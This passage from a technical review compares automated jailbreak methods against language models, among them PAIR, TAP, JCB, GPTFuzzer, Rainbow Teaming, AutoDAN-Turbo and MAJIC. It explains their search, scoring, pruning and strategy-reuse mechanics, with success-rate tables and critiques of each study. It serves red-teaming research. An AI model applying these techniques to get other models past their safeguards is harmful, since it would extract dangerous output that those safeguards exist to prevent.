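where P(engage) is the probability that the reply at least partly complies. If that probability is 0.8 and the specificity rating is 2 out of 3, m is about 0.53. The attacker model receives this as a 6 on a scale from 1 to 10, together with a sentence naming the main weakness.

JSB runs six threads, each with its own history and current strategy. When a reply engages with the request and beats the thread's previous best score, the thread keeps its strategy and tries to improve specificity or completeness, whichever is weaker, in the next candidate. Otherwise, it switches to a strategy it hasn't tried. A thread that has run out of strategies restarts from the best state found in any thread.

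That last rule makes the threads compete, so the full method is a form of tree search. But the main tests allowed only ten calls to the target. If six threads take turns, each gets at most two calls, too few to exhaust the six strategies. In practice, these tests measured linear refinement with a better judge and a rule for changing strategy.

The table gives the ASR on 100 AdvBench requests after ten target calls, with the HarmBench classifier as the final judge and Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker model throughout.

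| Target | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | TAP | JSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, average | 58.8% | 59.6% | 72.6% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 39% | 44% | 67% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% | 22% | 62% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 4% | 15% | 19% |

JSB also depended less on a strong attacker model. When Tan and colleagues replaced Mixtral with the weaker Vicuna-13B, JSB's ASR on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 86% to 78%, while PAIR's fell from 57% to 37%. One would expect this smaller drop if the judge did some of the diagnosis that PAIR leaves to the attacker model.

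It's unclear how much of JSB's improvement over PAIR comes from the feedback, because JSB also changes strategies and uses six threads, and Tan and colleagues report no test that varies the feedback alone. The ten-call limit may also have put PAIR at a disadvantage. They ran PAIR with 30 parallel streams, and if these advanced together, its first ten calls were all unrefined first attempts.

Selection is another possible cause, because each method's own judge picked the one reply per behaviour that was submitted for final scoring. A more accurate judge would raise the ASR by picking better replies, even if its feedback did not improve any candidate. Panfilov and colleagues scored every reply with a separate judge, which removes this advantage and may be why the choice of attack judge mattered so little in their results.

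JSB's rule for switching strategies helps when the search gets stuck, and its relevance check limits drift. It can do less about flat refusals. A reply that only refuses scores close to 0 however promising the candidate was, so the method can only switch strategies and try again. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the most resistant target for every method in the comparison, and JSB reached only 31% against it even with 40 calls.

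## Tree search: several candidates, branched and pruned

When a PAIR stream follows a poor approach, the program can only abandon that stream and start another. TAP, which Mehrotra and colleagues first posted in 2023, develops several candidates for the same behaviour at once and drops the weakest as it goes. It is the standard example of tree search, and researchers still used it as a baseline in 2026.

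### How TAP builds one level

Each node of the tree holds one prompt (not a strategy, as in TRAP) and the history of attempts that led to it. The root holds only the behaviour and an empty history. The branching factor b, the width w and the depth d limit the tree's size. The width is the largest number of candidates that can survive a level, and the depth is the largest number of levels. Each level has five steps:

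1. Branch: for each surviving candidate, the attacker model reads the history and writes b new candidates, each preceded by a short assessment of what to change.
2. Filter: an evaluator model compares each new candidate with the original behaviour, and the program deletes the off-topic ones.
3. Call: the program sends each remaining candidate to the target once.
4. Score: the evaluator model rates each reply from 1 to 10. Only a 10 counts as a success, which ends the search. Otherwise, the program adds the candidate, the reply and the score to that node's history.
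5. Prune: if more than w candidates remain, the program keeps the w with the highest scores and breaks ties arbitrarily.

Suppose b = 2 and w = 2, and candidates A and B have survived so far. The attacker model writes A1 and A2 from A, and B1 and B2 from B. The filter drops A2. The replies to A1, B1 and B2 score 3, 6 and 4, so B1 and B2 survive, and every later candidate will descend from B.

The competing branches don't share information. When the attacker model extends B1, its context includes the attempts that led to B1 but not the failures of A1 or B2. Mehrotra and colleagues kept the histories separate so that different branches could take different approaches.

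With a branching factor b of 1 and one root, TAP becomes linear refinement. The width w then has no effect, and the depth d limits the length of the chain. Switching off the filter as well gives a single PAIR stream. Setting w = 1 while b stays above 1 does not make the search linear, because TAP still generates b candidates at every level and keeps at most one.

### The upper bound on target calls

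If the filter drops nothing and no candidate succeeds, level k costs

b × min(b^(k−1), w)

target calls. Mehrotra and colleagues used b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10. From one root, the first level costs 4 calls and the second costs 16. Ten of those 16 candidates survive, so each of the remaining eight levels costs 40. The total is 4 + 16 + (8 × 40) = 340.

The paper gives a looser bound of w × b × d = 400. Its exact sum includes one level too many, which would give 380. The method as described allows only d levels, so the correct figure is 340.

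Filtering lowers the total considerably, because dropping a candidate also removes its would-be descendants. If the filter dropped exactly half of the candidates at every level, the first four levels would take 2, 4, 8 and 16 calls and the other six would take 20 each, or 150 in total.

### The original results

The main experiment used 50 AdvBench behaviours, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator for both methods. The averages include behaviours on which the attack failed.

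| Target | TAP: ASR | TAP: average target calls | PAIR: ASR | PAIR: average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| PaLM 2 | 98% | 16.2 | 86% | 27.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
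| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |

On seven of the nine targets, TAP averaged fewer than 30 calls, less than a tenth of the upper bound. Early success explains much of this, but not the result on Llama-2, where TAP failed on 96% of behaviours and still averaged only 66.4 calls. Its failed searches there averaged at most about 69 calls, presumably because the filter removed most of the candidates. Mehrotra and colleagues note that most of the prompts their attacker model wrote were off-topic.

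PAIR and TAP had different call limits. PAIR never succeeded on Llama-2 and averaged exactly 60 calls there, so 60 was evidently its maximum. TAP averaged almost twice as many on Claude 3 Opus. On most other targets TAP used fewer calls than PAIR on average, but some of its extra successes could still have come from longer searches than PAIR was allowed to run.

GPT-4 both steered the search and decided which attacks had succeeded. It wrongly accepted 13% of failed attacks and missed no real successes. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore rated the replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced them. TAP led PAIR on GPT-4-Turbo by 40 percentage points in GPT-4's ratings, but by only 18 in the human ratings. Results were similar on a second set of 123 requests, which the researchers generated only after finishing the first round of tests.

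### What branching and filtering each contribute

Mehrotra and colleagues also ran TAP on GPT-4-Turbo once without branching and once without the off-topic filter. Together with full TAP and PAIR, which has neither feature, these runs cover all four combinations of branching and filtering.

| New candidates per parent | Off-topic filter | ASR | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (PAIR) | no | 44% | 47.1 |
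| 1 | yes | 48% | 33.1 |
| 4 | no | 72% | 55.4 |
| 4 (TAP) | yes | 84% | 22.5 |

Branching accounts for most of the gain in ASR, and filtering accounts for most of the reduction in calls. Filtering also raised the ASR of the branching search by 12 points, even though it only deletes candidates. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that, without filtering, off-topic candidates can take all ten places at the end of a level and displace the on-topic ones. Seeing off-topic attempts in its history also made the attacker model up to 50% more likely to write another, although they had considered that it might learn from them.

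The test without branching probably makes branching look better than it is. Even with 40 runs per behaviour, the single chain failed on 52% of behaviours. It averaged 33.1 calls across all behaviours, so the failed ones averaged at most 64 calls, or 1.6 per run, although each run could have made ten. The filter probably ended most runs early, because a chain whose only new candidate is off-topic has nothing left to refine. If so, the 48% success rate comes from chains that mostly ended after one or two calls. A fairer linear search would have the attacker model generate a replacement and continue.

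The figures without the filter don't quite fit the published algorithm either. The search failed on 28% of behaviours, and at 340 calls per failure, the failures alone would have brought the average to 95. The reported average is 55.4, so the program must have sent fewer candidates than the algorithm allows.

### PAIR and TAP at equal target calls

Four studies from 2026 gave both methods the same maximum number of target calls. The table shows each study's ASR, as scored by its main judge and averaged over its targets. MaliciousInstruct is another set of 100 harmful requests.

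| Study | Test set | Maximum calls | PAIR | TAP | Targets on which PAIR led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | AdvBench | 10 | 32.7% | 70.9% | GPT-5.4 |
| Wen and colleagues | HarmBench | 10 | 39.7% | 54.6% | GPT-5.4 |
| Tan and colleagues, open models | AdvBench | 10 | 58.8% | 72.6% | none |
| Tan and colleagues, open models | MaliciousInstruct | 10 | 78.8% | 87.0% | none |
| Tan and colleagues, closed models | AdvBench | 10 | 21.0% | 48.0% | none |
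| He and colleagues | HarmBench | 100 | 60.8% | 70.3% | gpt-oss-120b |
| Nafi and colleagues | JailbreakBench | 160 | 27.5% | 40.7% | Vicuna-7B, GPT-4o-mini |

TAP leads on average in every row, so its advantage in the original paper did not come only from a higher limit. It is less clear that the tree explains the advantage.

One reason to doubt TAP's lead over PAIR is how PAIR was run. Its designers recommend many short streams, but Wen and colleagues ran it as one long chain. Tan and colleagues kept the 30 streams, which may have left no calls for refinement. TAP beat PAIR in both setups, which suggests that its lead does not depend on one poor choice of PAIR settings.

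However, ten calls allow only a shallow tree. Wen and colleagues set b = 3 and w = 3, so the first level takes three calls and the second takes nine, which means the calls run out before the second level is complete. By then, TAP has made three fresh starts and refined each of them once, which is close to what PAIR's designers recommend, with a filter added. Three short PAIR streams with the same filter might do about as well, but none of these comparisons tests that.

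Wen and colleagues also ran five of their eight targets with up to 30 calls. The larger budget barely changed TAP's average lead on those five, which evidently depended more on the benchmark. On AdvBench, the lead was 30 points at 10 calls and 29 at 30. On HarmBench, it was 7 points at 10 calls and 8 at 30.

Best-of-N can also make good use of a large budget. On Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found that TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% at 100 calls.

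The size of TAP's lead also depends on the judge. Tan and colleagues scored the same replies with a version of StrongREJECT. On the open models, TAP averaged 0.725 to PAIR's 0.716 on AdvBench, and 0.794 to PAIR's 0.796 on MaliciousInstruct. More of TAP's replies had counted as successes, but on average they were no more useful than PAIR's. In the tests by Nafi and colleagues, counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success put PAIR ahead on average, by 52% to 47%.

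### Why PAIR sometimes wins

The reversal on GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be chance. On the 520 AdvBench behaviours, PAIR led 29.4% to 19.6% at 10 calls and 45.2% to 28.5% at 30 calls. On 400 HarmBench behaviours, it led 22.0% to 10.8% at 10 calls and 32.3% to 16.8% at 30 calls. PAIR's lead on gpt-oss-120b, 30.5% to 22.5% on 200 behaviours, is less certain, and its lead on GPT-4o-mini was only three behaviours out of 100.

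The Vicuna-7B results are stranger. TAP had a 17% success rate and averaged 112 calls, while PAIR had a 49% success rate and averaged only 34. An error by the final judge can't explain the gap, because PAIR led by even more, 77% to 21%, when responses were checked only for refusal phrases. In the original experiments, TAP succeeded on 98% of behaviours against the larger Vicuna-13B, with about 12 calls each. This contrast suggests a problem with TAP's settings or implementation in the later test, but that is a guess. Nafi and colleagues adjusted the methods to fit a limit of 160 calls and do not state the values of b, w and d that they used for TAP.

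Judge errors could do more harm in tree search than in linear refinement. In PAIR, a wrong score misleads the attacker model but the chain continues, whereas in TAP a wrong score can permanently remove a promising candidate. The 13% error rate that Mehrotra and colleagues measured covers only whether a reply deserves a 10. Pruning depends on how well the judge ranks failed replies, which is a different and probably harder task.

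A judge that accepts a bad reply also ends the search too soon. This may have happened in the tests by Nafi and colleagues, where TAP averaged 4.6 calls on Llama-3-8B and failed on 32% of behaviours. Its failed searches therefore averaged at most about 14 calls out of a possible 160. Either TAP's evaluator accepted replies that the final judge rejected, or the search ran out of candidates. But premature stopping can't explain the GPT-5.4 results, because Wen and colleagues used the same judge to stop every attack and to score it.

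Pruning may also reduce the variety of approaches. Suppose that b = 3 and w = 3, and that the target refuses all nine candidates on the second level in the same words. All nine receive the same score, so the program keeps three at random. The chance that all three original approaches survive is 27/84, or about 32%. In the other two thirds of cases, the program drops at least one approach without any evidence that it was worse than the others.

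That mechanism would fit gpt-oss-120b, whose refusals are uniform. But the smaller gpt-oss-20b also has uniform refusals, and He and colleagues found that TAP beat PAIR on that model by 58.0% to 41.0%. The mechanism also doesn't explain the 10-call result on GPT-5.4. Unless the filter dropped some candidates, the budget ran out before the program had pruned any by score.

Depth is a more plausible explanation for the GPT-5.4 result. With 30 calls, PAIR could refine one prompt 29 times in a row, while TAP with b = 3 and w = 3 would complete only four levels. The longer chain would have an advantage if the target complies only after many revisions. The test on gpt-oss-120b also ran PAIR as a single chain, so it fits this explanation, but no one has varied depth alone on either target.

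The off-topic filter might also discard good candidates, because a request disguised well enough to get past a strong target may no longer look like the original behaviour. He and colleagues tested a related filter in their own attack, which rewrites each request and places it inside a piece of code. Rejecting rewrites that no longer looked harmful lowered the average ASR from 81.0% to 77.6%. Their filter checks for harmfulness rather than topic, so this evidence is only suggestive.

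TAP also makes more calls to auxiliary models than PAIR for the same number of target calls. In the 10-call tests by Wen and colleagues, TAP averaged 38.8 auxiliary calls per behaviour to write, filter and score candidates, compared with 7.2 for PAIR. The extra calls may explain part of TAP's lead on other targets, but they make its loss on GPT-5.4 more surprising.

Tree search may also depend more on a good attacker model than linear refinement does. When Tan and colleagues switched to Vicuna-13B, a weaker attacker, TAP's ASR on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 76% to 32%, five points below PAIR's. With 100 requests, that gap could be chance, but the difference between TAP's 44-point fall and PAIR's 20-point fall probably isn't. The weak attacker can't be the whole cause, since Mehrotra and colleagues also used Vicuna-13B and got high success rates, with GPT-4 filtering and scoring.

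## Cross-behaviour attacks: carrying success from one request to the next

PAIR and TAP start each behaviour with an empty history, even if they have already attacked many similar requests. Cross-behaviour attacks are based on the assumption that part of what makes a prompt succeed does not depend on the request inside it. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) calls a prompt that works for one kind of harm a stepping stone to others, because a small change may be enough to adapt it.

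A simple model makes the assumption more precise:

p(s, b) = a_s × h_b

Here p(s, b) is the probability that template s succeeds on behaviour b, a_s is the template's general strength, and h_b is how readily the target answers that request. Under this model, a success on one behaviour is evidence about a_s, and so about the template's chances on every other behaviour. Past results would not help in choosing a template if success depended only on the particular pairing of template and request, or if all templates were equally strong.

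Before running their own attack in *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) put 100 harmful questions into each of 77 human-written templates and sent every combination to three models.

| Target | Questions the best template worked on | Questions at least one template worked on | Working templates per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99 | 100 | 57.1 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 99 | 100 | 22.4 |
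| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20 | 54 | 0.96 |

On the two weaker targets, a good enough template worked for almost any request, but success on Llama-2 depended heavily on the request, and for 46 questions none of the 77 templates worked.

Those 46 questions allow a better test because no template had worked on them, so the templates' earlier successes all came from the other 54. Yu and colleagues attacked each of the 46 with up to 500 queries, altering the templates along the way. Starting from the five templates with the most earlier successes, the attack succeeded on all 46 questions and averaged 22 queries. Starting from all 77, it succeeded on 43 and averaged 178 queries. Starting only from templates that had failed on all 100 questions, it succeeded on 21 and averaged 359. Success on other requests was therefore a good guide to which templates were worth developing, at least on this 2023 model.

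### How JCB shares success

Gohil posted JCB in March 2025 and revised the paper that December. Before any attack, a language model writes 20 seeds, which are stories with a gap for the request. The same 20 seeds serve for every target, and each starts with a weight of 1. The program then repeats this loop:

1. Pick a random behaviour from those not yet solved.
2. Draw a seed with probability proportional to its weight.
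3. Insert the request and vary the seed's wording by swapping in synonyms, leaving the request itself unchanged.
4. Send the prompt to the target, and have a judge model rate the reply from 1 to 10.
5. If the rating is above 8.5, add 1 to the seed's weight and mark the behaviour as solved. Otherwise, change nothing.

The program stops after 4,000 target calls or five hours. With 400 behaviours, the call limit allows at most ten calls each on average, though the hard ones get more as the easy ones drop out. The program does not add successful variations to the pool, so it carries only a list of 20 weights from one behaviour to the next.

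If one seed succeeds twice before any other succeeds at all, its weight rises to 3 and its chance of selection rises from 1/20 to 3/22, or about 14%. How much this helps depends on how much the seeds differ, and it makes no difference if they are all equally good. Suppose the favoured seed works half the time and the others work one time in ten. With equal weights, a call succeeds 12% of the time. This rises to 15% when the good seed has a weight of 3, and to 25% after that seed has succeeded ten times.

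The weights count only successes, so a seed that worked on two of two attempts has the same weight as one that worked on two of fifty. Since heavier seeds are tried more often, a seed that succeeds early by luck can keep gaining weight.

### Strong on older models, weak on newer ones

On HarmBench, JCB's attack success rate averaged 60.95% over 21 models, most of them open models from 2023, compared with 51.5% for TAP and 45.9% for PAIR. JCB did particularly well on GPT-3.5-Turbo (76.75% to TAP's 39.2%). It did worse than TAP on Qwen-14B (38.0% to 48.8%) and much worse on R2D2 (19.5% to 60.8%), a model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained to resist attacks.

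Gohil took the PAIR and TAP figures from HarmBench's 2024 results instead of rerunning those methods. GPT-4.1, the judge that guided JCB, did not exist at the time. The choice of judge greatly affects JCB's results. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, JCB's ASR on GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 38.75%, about the same as TAP's. When a failed attack is wrongly scored as a success, JCB stops attacking that behaviour and also favours the wrong seed on all the others.

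JCB reached 86.25% on DeepSeek-V3.1 and 55.25% on Llama 4 Maverick, but only 10.25% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and 8.75% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gohil compares the Claude results with older attacks' results on Claude 2.1, which is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on the same model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide a closer comparison in *ASTRA*. They ran PAIR and TAP on the 400 HarmBench text behaviours with up to ten calls each, close to JCB's average allowance, and three of their target models were the same versions Gohil used.

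| Target | PAIR | TAP | JCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 41.0% | 42.25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.0% | 36.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 10.8% | 8.75% |

The PAIR and TAP figures come from a different judge, so small differences mean little. Still, JCB has no lead here comparable to its lead on the older models.

### Does the gain come from sharing or from good seeds?

Gohil added JCB's parts one at a time, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the only target.

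| Configuration | ASR |
|---|---|
| Seeds based on all ten themes from an earlier study of jailbreaks | 59.00% |
| Seeds based on the two most successful themes | 66.00% |
| The same, with selection by past success | 70.50% |
| The same, with synonym variation | 76.75% |

Only the third row includes sharing between behaviours, which added 4.5 points, or 18 behaviours out of 400. Better themes added 7 points and synonyms added 6.25. The first configuration, which shares nothing, already did better than TAP's published 39.2%. Most of JCB's success on this target evidently came from its seeds and judge.

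A test with other seed writers supports this. When Llama 4 Maverick wrote the seeds, the full method reached 52.25%. With GPT-5.1 it reached only 34.5%, because GPT-5.1 refused to write prompts meant to remove another model's safeguards and produced milder stories. Changing the seed writer could lower the result by 42 points, over nine times the gain from sharing.

The ablation may understate the benefit of sharing. Gohil ran the targets at temperature 0, so without synonym variation there are only 20 different prompts worth trying on each behaviour. Weighting the seeds can change how soon the search finds a working prompt, but not whether one exists, so sharing could save more calls than the gain in ASR suggests. A clearer test would be to run the full method with its weights frozen at 1 and compare calls and ASR, but Gohil does not report one.

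How the program uses past results to choose seeds also matters. The ε-greedy rule, which usually picks the seed with the best record and occasionally picks at random, gave only 38.75%. Unweighted selection had given 66% even without synonyms, so relying too heavily on a favourite seed seems to have been worse than ignoring past results. A rule that gives extra credit to seldom-tried seeds reached 70.25%, still below the simple weighted draw.

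### Three other ways to store past success

JCB can only reweight the seeds it started with. GPTFuzzer, Rainbow Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also add new material as they run.

| Method | What it stores | How it selects | When it updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCB | weights for 20 fixed seeds | random draw by weight | after each success |
| GPTFuzzer | a growing pool of templates | past success, with credit for seldom-tried templates | when a new template works |
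| Rainbow Teaming | one prompt for each pair of risk and style | random prompt, aimed at a weak cell | when a new prompt beats the current one |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | described strategies | similarity of the target's reply to earlier replies | when one prompt scores higher than another |

### GPTFuzzer's template pool

GPTFuzzer, from September 2023, borrows its design from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs and keeping those that expose something new. It starts with a pool of human-written templates, selects one and has ChatGPT mutate it, for example by shortening it or crossing it with another template. It then inserts the harmful questions and sends the results to the target. A small classifier, trained on hand-labelled replies, judges the target's answers.

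The version that attacks many questions together tries each new template on all 100 questions and adds it to the pool if it works on at least one. A budget of 50,000 queries is therefore enough to test 500 new templates.

To select a template, the program organises the pool as a family tree, with each template below the one it came from. It starts at the root and moves repeatedly to the child with the highest score:

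score = r̄ + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the child's average reward, n is how often the program has visited it, N is how often the program has visited its parent, and c is a constant. The first term favours templates that have worked, and the second favours those the program has seldom tried. Yu and colleagues worried that this score would still lead the search back to one successful family, so they made two changes. The program sometimes stops partway down and mutates an ancestor, and it reduces the reward for long lines of descent:

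adjusted reward = max(r − αL, β)

L is the length of the path from the root, α is the penalty per step, and β is a minimum. With invented values of α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, a template that works on every question (r = 1) earns 0.7 at the end of a path of length 3, but only 0.2 at length 9.

These rules made a large difference on Llama-2-7B. The table shows the share of the 100 questions on which the best template succeeded, and the share on which at least one of the best five did.

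| Selection | Best template | Best five |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written templates, no search | 20% | 47% |
| Random | 37% | 55% |
| Each template in turn | 29% | 59% |
| Score without the two changes | 55% | 81% |
| Full method | 60% | 87% |

In GPTFuzzer, using past success to select templates raised the best template's result by about 20 points, much more than in JCB. A likely reason is that GPTFuzzer makes new templates from the ones it selects, so a good template leads to more good ones, whereas JCB returns to the same 20 seeds. The GPTFuzzer figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best templates using the same questions they scored them on.

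GPTFuzzer no longer works well against some targets. Liu, Chen and colleagues allowed it ten calls per request and measured success rates of 78.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 3.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.0% on GPT-4.1 and 2.3% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ten calls leave little room for mutation, so these results mostly measure the effectiveness of the starting templates, which have been public for years.

### Rainbow Teaming's archive

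Rainbow Teaming (February 2024) adapts MAP-Elites, a search algorithm that sorts solutions into a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. Its grid crosses ten categories of risk, such as fraud, with ten styles of attack, such as role-play, so it holds 100 prompts.

At each step, the program draws a random prompt from the archive and chooses a different cell for it, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new cell's risk and then to fit its style. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original. Otherwise, it sends the new prompt to the target, and the new prompt replaces the cell's current one if a judge finds that it drew a more unsafe reply.

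A judge that compares two replies can still prefer one when both are very harmful. If the judge instead scores each reply separately on a fixed scale, no later prompt can beat one that has already earned the highest score.

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the control that JCB lacks. In one variant, each prompt could produce new prompts only for its own cell, while the rest of the method stayed the same. In another, the program wrote every prompt from scratch, without using the archive. The full method beat both on Llama-2-7B, which is direct evidence that reusing prompts across kinds of harm helps.

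After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the archive's prompts worked on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and 98% worked on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. These figures are not comparable with the HarmBench results because Rainbow Teaming writes its own harmful requests, so the search can settle on whichever request in a category the target is most likely to answer.

The researchers also tested Rainbow Teaming on the 100 fixed behaviours of JailbreakBench, again with Llama-2-7B as the target. It succeeded on seven behaviours according to the benchmark's own classifier and on 41 according to Llama Guard. PAIR, with the same prompt-writing model and twice as many prompts, succeeded on one and 11 respectively. Rainbow Teaming's success rate on these fixed requests was far below 92% under either classifier.

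### AutoDAN-Turbo's strategy library

AutoDAN-Turbo, from October 2024, stores descriptions of what made a prompt better. In a warm-up stage, it attacks 50 requests without any strategies and logs each prompt, reply and score. It then draws pairs of entries from the log. If one prompt scored higher than the other, a summariser model names and defines the strategy that seems to explain the improvement. The summariser's input includes the list of existing strategies, to keep it from adding duplicates.

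The library indexes each strategy by an embedding (a list of numbers that represents meaning) of the reply that the weaker prompt received. A strategy that once overcame a certain kind of refusal may overcome a similar one, whatever the request. The first attempt on a behaviour uses no strategy, because there is no reply to compare yet. After that, the program finds the 2k stored replies closest to the latest one and, from their strategies, keeps the k with the largest score gains.

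Suppose k = 2 and the four closest entries have gains of 1, 3, 4 and 6. The program keeps those with gains of 4 and 6. Because the larger gain is above 5, it gives the attacker model only the strategy with a gain of 6. If the best gain were between 2 and 5, the attacker model would receive all the strategies in that range and could combine them. If no gain reached 2, the program would instruct the attacker model to avoid these strategies and invent another.

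With Llama-3-70B as the attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo averaged an ASR of 57.7% over eight targets on HarmBench, compared with 33.1% for Rainbow Teaming, 26.0% for TAP and 22.8% for PAIR. It reached 88.5% on GPT-4-Turbo. However, AutoDAN-Turbo had already built its library over five rounds of attacks on the same 400 requests, so the test did not use new behaviours. Liu, Li and colleagues gave the other methods the same total number of iterations. On a separate set of requests, AutoDAN-Turbo's ASR fell by less than 4%, so memory of particular requests explains little of its lead. Building the library takes many attack attempts, and He and colleagues count such stored experience among the resources a method uses.

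ASTRA, introduced in November 2025, keeps failures as well as successes, sorting strategies into effective, promising and ineffective. It retrieves them by the similarity of the requests, not of the replies. Its success rate over five targets averaged 71.9% with ten calls per request, compared with 48.5% without retrieval. Removing only the effective strategies lowered the average to 58.6%, and removing only the ineffective ones lowered it to 65.4%, so the record of failures also helped.

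The 23-point loss without retrieval is larger than any loss in JCB's ablation, but it may not all come from sharing between behaviours. ASTRA stores a strategy after every attempt, including earlier attempts at the current request, which match it most closely. If the program searches the library again after each failure, it will retrieve strategies from those attempts first, much as PAIR rereads its history. The same model also steered the search and scored the results.

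### Do shared attacks converge on a few patterns?

The main objection to reuse is that it narrows the search. A program that favours attacks that have worked will produce similar ones, and may reach a high ASR while testing only one or two weaknesses. Yu and colleagues concede that GPTFuzzer's templates often share expressions and structures, and that it has trouble finding new attack patterns.

*Chasing Moving Targets* uses a measure that shows how fast this can happen. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) counts the strategies in effective use as 2^H, where

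H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

and p_i is the share of attacks that use strategy i. Twenty equally common strategies give a count of 20. Applied to JCB's selection probabilities, the count starts at 20 and falls to about 8 once a single seed has 20 successes and the others have none.

AutoDAN-Turbo's library also stops growing. Liu, Li and colleagues waited until 3,000 iterations had produced no new strategy, then added seven human-designed ones. With Llama-2-7B as the target, the library grew from 73 strategies to 86, and the ASR rose from 36.6% to 40.8%. With GPT-4-Turbo as the target and a stronger attacker model, the ASR rose from 88.5% to 93.4%. Evidently the search had stopped finding new strategies while useful ones remained. A third pairing of attacker and target shows a larger gain, from 73.8% to 81.9%, but this gain is doubtful because the paper's main results give 83.8% for the same pairing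 without the human-designed strategies.

The problem is worse when the reuse happens through training. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes three runs that trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning. The success rate of a single attack rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 81%, while the average distance between attacks written for the same behaviour fell by 35% to 40%.

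Researchers have tried several ways to keep the prompts varied. GPTFuzzer penalises long lines of descent, and Rainbow Teaming uses a grid in which a prompt competes only with others of the same risk and style. Nearly identical prompts can still fill many cells of the grid, so Rainbow Teaming also filters out close copies. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed this filter, the ASR rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of word overlap between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79. *RainbowPlus* (2025) relaxes the limit of one prompt per cell, so that a good prompt no longer has to replace another good one.

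*Chasing Moving Targets* reports that an attacker trained alone collapsed onto one dominant tactic, while one trained together with the defender kept nearly three times as many strategies in effective use. *CoFiBreak* (2026) directly rewards variety in multi-turn attacks. It found 1.6 to 2 times as many successful detailed strategies as the strongest alternative, though its fixed list of strategy types can't expand during training. *AutoRISE* (2026) includes diversity, novelty and coverage in the score its search maximises. It also points out that in AutoDAN-Turbo and similar systems, the code that turns strategies into prompts stays fixed, which limits how far a growing library can change the attack.

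Whether convergence matters depends on the target and the purpose. One human-written template worked on 99 of 100 questions for ChatGPT in 2023, so a search that settled on it would have lost almost nothing in ASR. On Llama-2, GPTFuzzer's best template worked on 60% of the questions and its best five on 87%, so settling on the best one would have lost 27 percentage points. Variety matters more to a developer who wants to train a model against attacks, because near-copies of one prompt add little to the training data. But a prompt that spreads through the whole archive is also informative, because it exposes a weakness that doesn't depend on the topic.

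## Modular attacks: a controller over several methods

The case for putting a controller over several methods is that no single method performs best on every target or category of harm. When Nafi and colleagues compared four black-box attacks on JailbreakBench, TAP led on three of the six targets and five of the ten categories of harm, and the other methods led on the rest.

### Modules, interfaces and controllers

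A module must be able to produce an attack on its own, and can be as small as a fixed template or as large as a full run of TAP. A shared interface is a common format for each module's input and output. In JailbreakSkill, every module takes a behaviour, returns a candidate and comes with a short description of when to use it, so the controller can treat all modules alike, however they work inside. Wen and colleagues argue that earlier systems tied each attack to one program's prompts, memory format and code, so adding a method meant changing the program.

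JailbreakSkill's interface also restricts modules to methods that produce a prompt in a single rewrite. When a published attack relied on a search, Wen and colleagues kept only the rewriting step, provided it worked on its own. PAIR's loop therefore cannot be a module in JailbreakSkill, although it is one in LASH.

A controller can choose which module to try next, blend the outputs of several modules into one candidate, or revise the set of modules. MAJIC chooses, LASH blends, and JailbreakSkill chooses in its first stage and revises in its second. Other systems mix these jobs more freely. MemoAttack, the system in *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*, picks a branch of the search and then decides whether to reuse a stored skill, alter one or create a new one. *REPRO* combines a statistical rule for choosing strategies with a population of prompts that it crosses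 with one another.

### MAJIC: choosing by what has just failed

MAJIC (AAAI 2026) has a pool of five kinds of disguise, including role-play and changes of wording. After each failure, it picks the next disguise with probabilities that depend only on which disguise just failed. The sequence of disguises is therefore a Markov chain, and the entry M_ij of its transition matrix is the probability of trying disguise j after disguise i fails.

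Qi and colleagues filled in the matrix from their practice attacks on a local model, Llama-3-8B. Whenever disguise i failed there, the attacker model applied disguise j on top of the failed prompt. This gave a success rate for every pair:

A_ij = (successes of j after i failed) / (failures of i)

The softmax function then turns each row of success rates into probabilities:

M_ij = exp(A_ij / T) / Σ_k exp(A_ik / T)

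The lower the temperature T, the more strongly the program favours the module most likely to succeed. Suppose that after module A fails, retrying A succeeds 10% of the time, switching to B 60% and switching to C 30%. With T = 1, the program picks A, B and C with probabilities of 26%, 43% and 32%. With T = 0.2, the probabilities are 6%, 77% and 17%.

During the attack on the real target, the program updates the matrix after each attempt:

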